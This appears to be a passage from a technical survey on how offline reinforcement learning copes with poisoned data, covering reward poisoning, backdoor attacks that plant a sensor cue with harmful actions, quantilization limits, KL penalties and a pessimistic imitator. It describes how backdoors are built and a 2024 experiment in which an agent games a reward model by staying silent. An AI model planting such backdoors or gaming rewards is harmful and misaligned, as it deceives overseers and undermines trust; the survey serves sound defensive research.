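Xu and colleagues allowed the attacker the same total amount of change as reversing the signs of 30% of the rewards at random. This holds the combined size of the errors constant, but not the share of records changed. They tested IQL, CQL and TD3-BC, which adds a cloning term to the usual goal of maximising value. The scores, averaged over five runs, were:

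| Log and algorithm | True rewards | 30% reversed at random | Chosen rewards | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
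| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The chosen rewards reduced the total score by 32% and the random reversals by 15%. Most of the damage from the random reversals came on the last log, where they did slightly more harm than the chosen rewards. On the other five logs, the random reversals reduced the total by only 3%, compared with 25% for the chosen rewards. An older attack adapted from online learning reduced IQL's score on the HalfCheetah log to 1.7, so the chosen rewards aren't the strongest possible attack.

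The final column mostly fits the survival instinct. With every reward reversed, scores fell to about zero on the three medium-replay logs, while CQL kept 83% of its score on the Walker2d medium log, which has a strong length bias. But the CQL result contradicts Li and colleagues, who reported that CQL failed on Walker2d, so implementation details probably matter.

TD3-BC's collapse on Hopper is also unexpected, because longer trajectories are better there too. The collapse may be due to how the log records falls. If the log marks a fall as the end of the episode, the learner counts no rewards after it, so negative rewards favor falling early. Li and colleagues removed these final records from the Hopper and Walker2d logs before training on false rewards, which would leave the learner with no data beyond a fall and a strong incentive to avoid one.

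On the Hopper medium-expert log, the chosen rewards also harmed three other algorithms, but AWAC did much better than the rest. Like IQL, AWAC trains its policy to copy logged actions, giving more weight to the better ones. The attacker needs the whole log but doesn't need to know the victim's algorithm. Xu and colleagues always planned the attack with a different algorithm from the one they attacked.

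### False actions, states and next states

When only the rewards are false, a policy can still stay close to a record of genuine behaviour, but false actions and states corrupt that record. Yet cloning, which relied on the record most, was the least affected method in the 2023 tests by Yang and colleagues. With random noise in 30% of the data, it lost 0.4% of its performance. EDAC and MSG, two pessimistic methods that train many value functions and rely on the lower estimates, lost the most, more than 60%. They were especially vulnerable to false observations and false next states.

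Pessimism offers little protection here because the penalty comes from the same data as the value estimates. EDAC and MSG measure an action's uncertainty by how much their value functions differ on it. False next states can distort both the values and the differences between them, and the policy is then trained to choose the action with the highest value after the penalty. A policy that copies logged actions can't move far towards an action just because its value is overestimated. This would explain why IQL did so badly without its copying step.

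IQL resisted false rewards and actions fairly well, but false next states hurt it badly. IQL depends on value estimates to decide which actions to copy, and false next states gave its Q-function extreme targets. Robust IQL uses a Huber loss to limit the effect of such targets. False rewards hardly changed the distribution of targets. Noisy observations also lowered IQL's score considerably, although Yang and colleagues count them among the errors that it resists.

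A policy whose score drops little under corruption can still be poor. Cloning started from such a low score that it beat IQL only when the next states were corrupted. Its score was stable only while the errors in the actions were random.

Later tests suggest that how an algorithm selects actions near the logged ones matters as much as staying near them. In the 2025 poisoning experiments by Qiu and colleagues, IQL lost less than half as much performance as BCQ and BEAR, although BCQ and BEAR both keep the policy's actions near logged ones. They then choose among those nearby actions by estimated value, so an attacker who corrupts the estimates can still steer the choice.

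*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. It compared its own method, DriftQL, with ReBRAC, which penalises departures from logged actions. DriftQL did better at every level of corruption on a task with a cube. In a maze, ReBRAC did better at the lower levels, but DriftQL's performance declined more slowly and overtook ReBRAC's at 40%. If the robot carried out the random actions, the log contained poor behaviour but accurate next states, which is a milder problem than false records.

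Missing records can also make conservatism harm a policy. If an attacker makes rare manoeuvres look common, as Zhou and colleagues did, both copying and pessimism will make the policy less likely to use them.

### Planted behaviour that looks familiar

Because CQL penalises unfamiliar actions, one might expect it to resist a backdoor. But the planted actions are in the log, and the attacker can choose ones that resemble genuine actions. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, tested such an attack on CQL, IQL and BCQ. They altered 5% of the records in logs from three simulated robots, pairing the cue with harmful actions and high false rewards. The cue was one sensor reading fixed at a high but normal value, in combinations that rarely occur naturally. Compared with the same policy's return without the cue, the losses were:

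| Robot and timing of the cue | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, every 10 steps | 87% | 90% | 82% |
| Walker2d, every 50 steps | 7% | 26% | 25% |
| HalfCheetah, every 10 steps | 39% | 49% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah, every 50 steps | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Hopper, every 10 steps | 98% | 97% | 48% |
| Hopper, every 50 steps | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Conservatism therefore did not reliably protect any of the three algorithms. IQL's copying step didn't help, probably because the false rewards gave the planted actions large weights. The losses were much smaller when the cue was rare, perhaps because the robots had time to recover between harmful actions.

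Changing a sensor reading every ten steps could harm even a clean policy, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a test of this. However, their attack on CQL with the same cue but randomly chosen records reduced performance by 15% on Walker2d, 31% on HalfCheetah and 48% on Hopper, so the cue alone probably can't account for the near-total losses on Walker2d and Hopper. Their results have no error bars.

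The attack chose records with large errors in their estimated values. Doubling the share of poisoned records to 10% made the attack easier to notice, because CQL's normal return on Hopper fell from 1,941 to 937.

### How far selection can amplify a bad share

Many offline methods copy the log but favor actions with high estimated values. A quantilizer does this in a way that makes it possible to calculate an exact limit on the harm. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. The quantilizer ranks a base policy's actions by estimated value, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

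A quantilizer keeps only the best-rated fraction q of the base policy's probability and divides by q to bring the total back to 1, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Behaviour with probability ε under the base policy can therefore rise to at most ε/q. At q = 10%, a 1% share of bad behaviour grows to 10% if all of it is among the best rated, stays near 1% if the ratings are unrelated to it, and disappears if it's rated worst. Once q is as small as ε, all of the quantilizer's behaviour may be bad.

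The limit holds for any rewards, including false ones. If 1% of the behaviour in the log is bad and the operator can accept 5%, any q of at least 20% keeps the policy within that tolerance. By contrast, a policy that takes the action with the highest reward could choose the bad one every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applied quantilization to logs by ranking the demonstrations by recorded reward and cloning the best ones. In the driving example, ten of 1,000 drives are bad. If someone has inflated the rewards of those ten so that they rank highest, keeping the top 100 drives raises the bad share from 1% to 10%, and keeping only the top ten raises it to 100%.

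Carey also states the guarantee as a limit on average harm. If the demonstrations cause an average of k units of harm that the recorded reward leaves out, a quantilizer causes an average of at most k/q. For example, if 1% of drives are bad and each bad drive does 100 units of harm, k is 1, and the limit at q = 10% is 10 units per drive. This guarantee requires that the omitted effects can only be harmful. If they can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

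In Carey's three experiments, on two control tasks and a pinball game, quantilizers always did better than agents that maximised a flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation on Hopper, with q at 1%, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory had predicted the best result for pinball, the only task where its guarantee applied.

The limit also weakens if the quantilizer makes a new selection at every step. Each selection can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of actions by 1/q. With q at 50%, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024. Selecting whole trajectories avoids this, but requires enough of them to rank. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

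*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. Contamination makes that question harder because the share of bad behaviour can vary widely between situations. If 250 planted records in a log of 500,000 are the only ones that show a certain roadside mark, they make up 0.05% of the log, but the base policy may accelerate nearly every time it sees the mark. Multiplying 0.05% by 1/q therefore gives no useful limit on how often a quantilizer would accelerate at the mark.

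### A penalty for departing from a learned policy

Developers of language models usually keep a model close to its base policy with a penalty based on KL divergence. For a policy π and a base policy β, this is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

summed over the actions a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is infinite if π ever takes an action that β never takes, so behaviour that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

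Staying close to the data protects much less against behaviour that is rare in the data than against behaviour that is absent from it. Raising an action's probability from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. A quantilizer at q = 10% has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from its base policy and can raise a bad action's probability from 1% to at most 10%. A different policy with the same divergence could raise it to about 64%, because a limit on KL divergence constrains an average over actions, not each action separately.

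Over a whole episode, the divergence needed for bad behaviour depends heavily on whether the base policy has memory. If ten drives in 1,000 consist entirely of swerves, a clone with memory that has swerved once will predict more swerving. An optimiser can therefore swerve for all 500 steps while diverging from the clone by only 4.6 nats, all of it at the start. Without memory, the clone gives swerving a probability of 1% at every step, so 500 swerves would require a divergence of about 2,300 nats. Memory therefore makes bad drives easier for an optimiser to select, even though it made them less frequent in plain cloning.

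The problem can arise even when all the demonstrations are good. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that training makes an imitator likely to do what the demonstrator does, but may leave some probability on things the demonstrator would never do. Suppose the demonstrator never swerves but the imitator swerves 1% of the time. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

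An ideal Bayesian imitator assigns weight to every computable explanation of the demonstrations, with more weight on simpler ones. One explanation is that the demonstrator behaves normally until some new event occurs, and then pursues the highest possible reward. Until the event occurs, this fits the data as well as the explanation that the demonstrator always behaves normally, so the data can't rule it out. If describing the extra rule takes 20 bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the normal explanation. A policy that follows it therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long the behaviour lasts.

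More demonstrations hardly help, because they only rule out explanations that involve events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data increases, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Backdoors depend on the same lack of evidence about new events. Planted records could make an explanation involving such an event far more probable than its simplicity alone would.

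A 2024 experiment used Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art open model, both as the base policy and to play a student. An agent playing the teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few replies, after which the base model itself predicted more silence.

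A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, even though the budget per token was smaller. The experiment doesn't test the full theory, because although silence was easy for the base model to continue, its simplicity didn't come from its high reward.

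### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps the explanations that are still reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three explanations remain, under which the driver brakes with probability 100%, 99% or 95% and otherwise accelerates. The imitator then brakes with probability 95%, never accelerates, and asks a human what to do with the remaining 5% probability.

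If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A KL penalty towards this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one towards the demonstrator. A low enough threshold for keeping explanations ensures that the true one is in the set with any desired probability. The probability that the imitator asks for help also tends to zero, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum over all time.

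No one knows how to compute this imitator for realistic problems. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method may also leave the agent unable to act when no human is available, and it could prevent useful behaviour that no human would think of.

The guarantee does not protect against contaminated data, because it requires demonstrators who can be trusted to avoid the bad outcome in question. If 1% of the logged steps show swerving, then under the theorem the demonstrator is someone who swerves 1% of the time. As the imitator learns this, it may give swerving a probability close to 1%, which an optimiser can then increase. The imitator would probably ask for help at a junction with an unfamiliar mark, but not if it had already learned what to do there from planted records.

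### When closeness helps

If only the rewards are in doubt, staying close to the data protects a policy as long as every way of doing so is acceptable. Li and colleagues suggest checking this by training the same algorithm on zero, random and negated rewards. They divide the best achievable return by the difference between it and the lowest return from the three runs, so a higher score means the wrong rewards did less harm. If the best achievable return is 100, a lowest return of 90 gives a score of 10, and a lowest return of 20 gives 1.25. The check requires a way to measure true returns, and an attacker may find rewards that do more damage than those three.

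The value of a diverse log depends on how many rewards are wrong. When only a small share are wrong, broad coverage makes it harder for an adversary to dominate the evidence about any one action. A narrow log of good behaviour is safer when nearly all are wrong, because broad coverage gives a pessimistic learner more bad policies to choose from. A pessimistic learner can allow for false records, for example with the √ε penalty, but with partial coverage it needs an upper bound on their share.

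If the logged actions may be false, copying them works well as long as the errors are scattered and genuine actions outnumber false ones in each situation. It fails in situations where consistent false actions outnumber genuine ones, even if they are a tiny share of the whole log. Selecting for high rewards makes this worse if the false records also have inflated rewards. Pessimistic value estimates can't correct it either, because they penalize actions whose value is uncertain, and false actions that are common in the data don't look uncertain.

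In that case, deleting bad records is likely to work better than correcting their rewards. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling can't easily remove a harmful bias, since the learner will still tend to stay within the logged behaviour. When they deleted every record with a safety cost from a set of test logs, ordinary pessimistic algorithms did about as well as the best specialised safety methods on most tasks. The exception was a group of tasks that involved moving in circles, where the other methods also struggled. The unsafe records in that test were labelled correctly, which an adversary would try to prevent.
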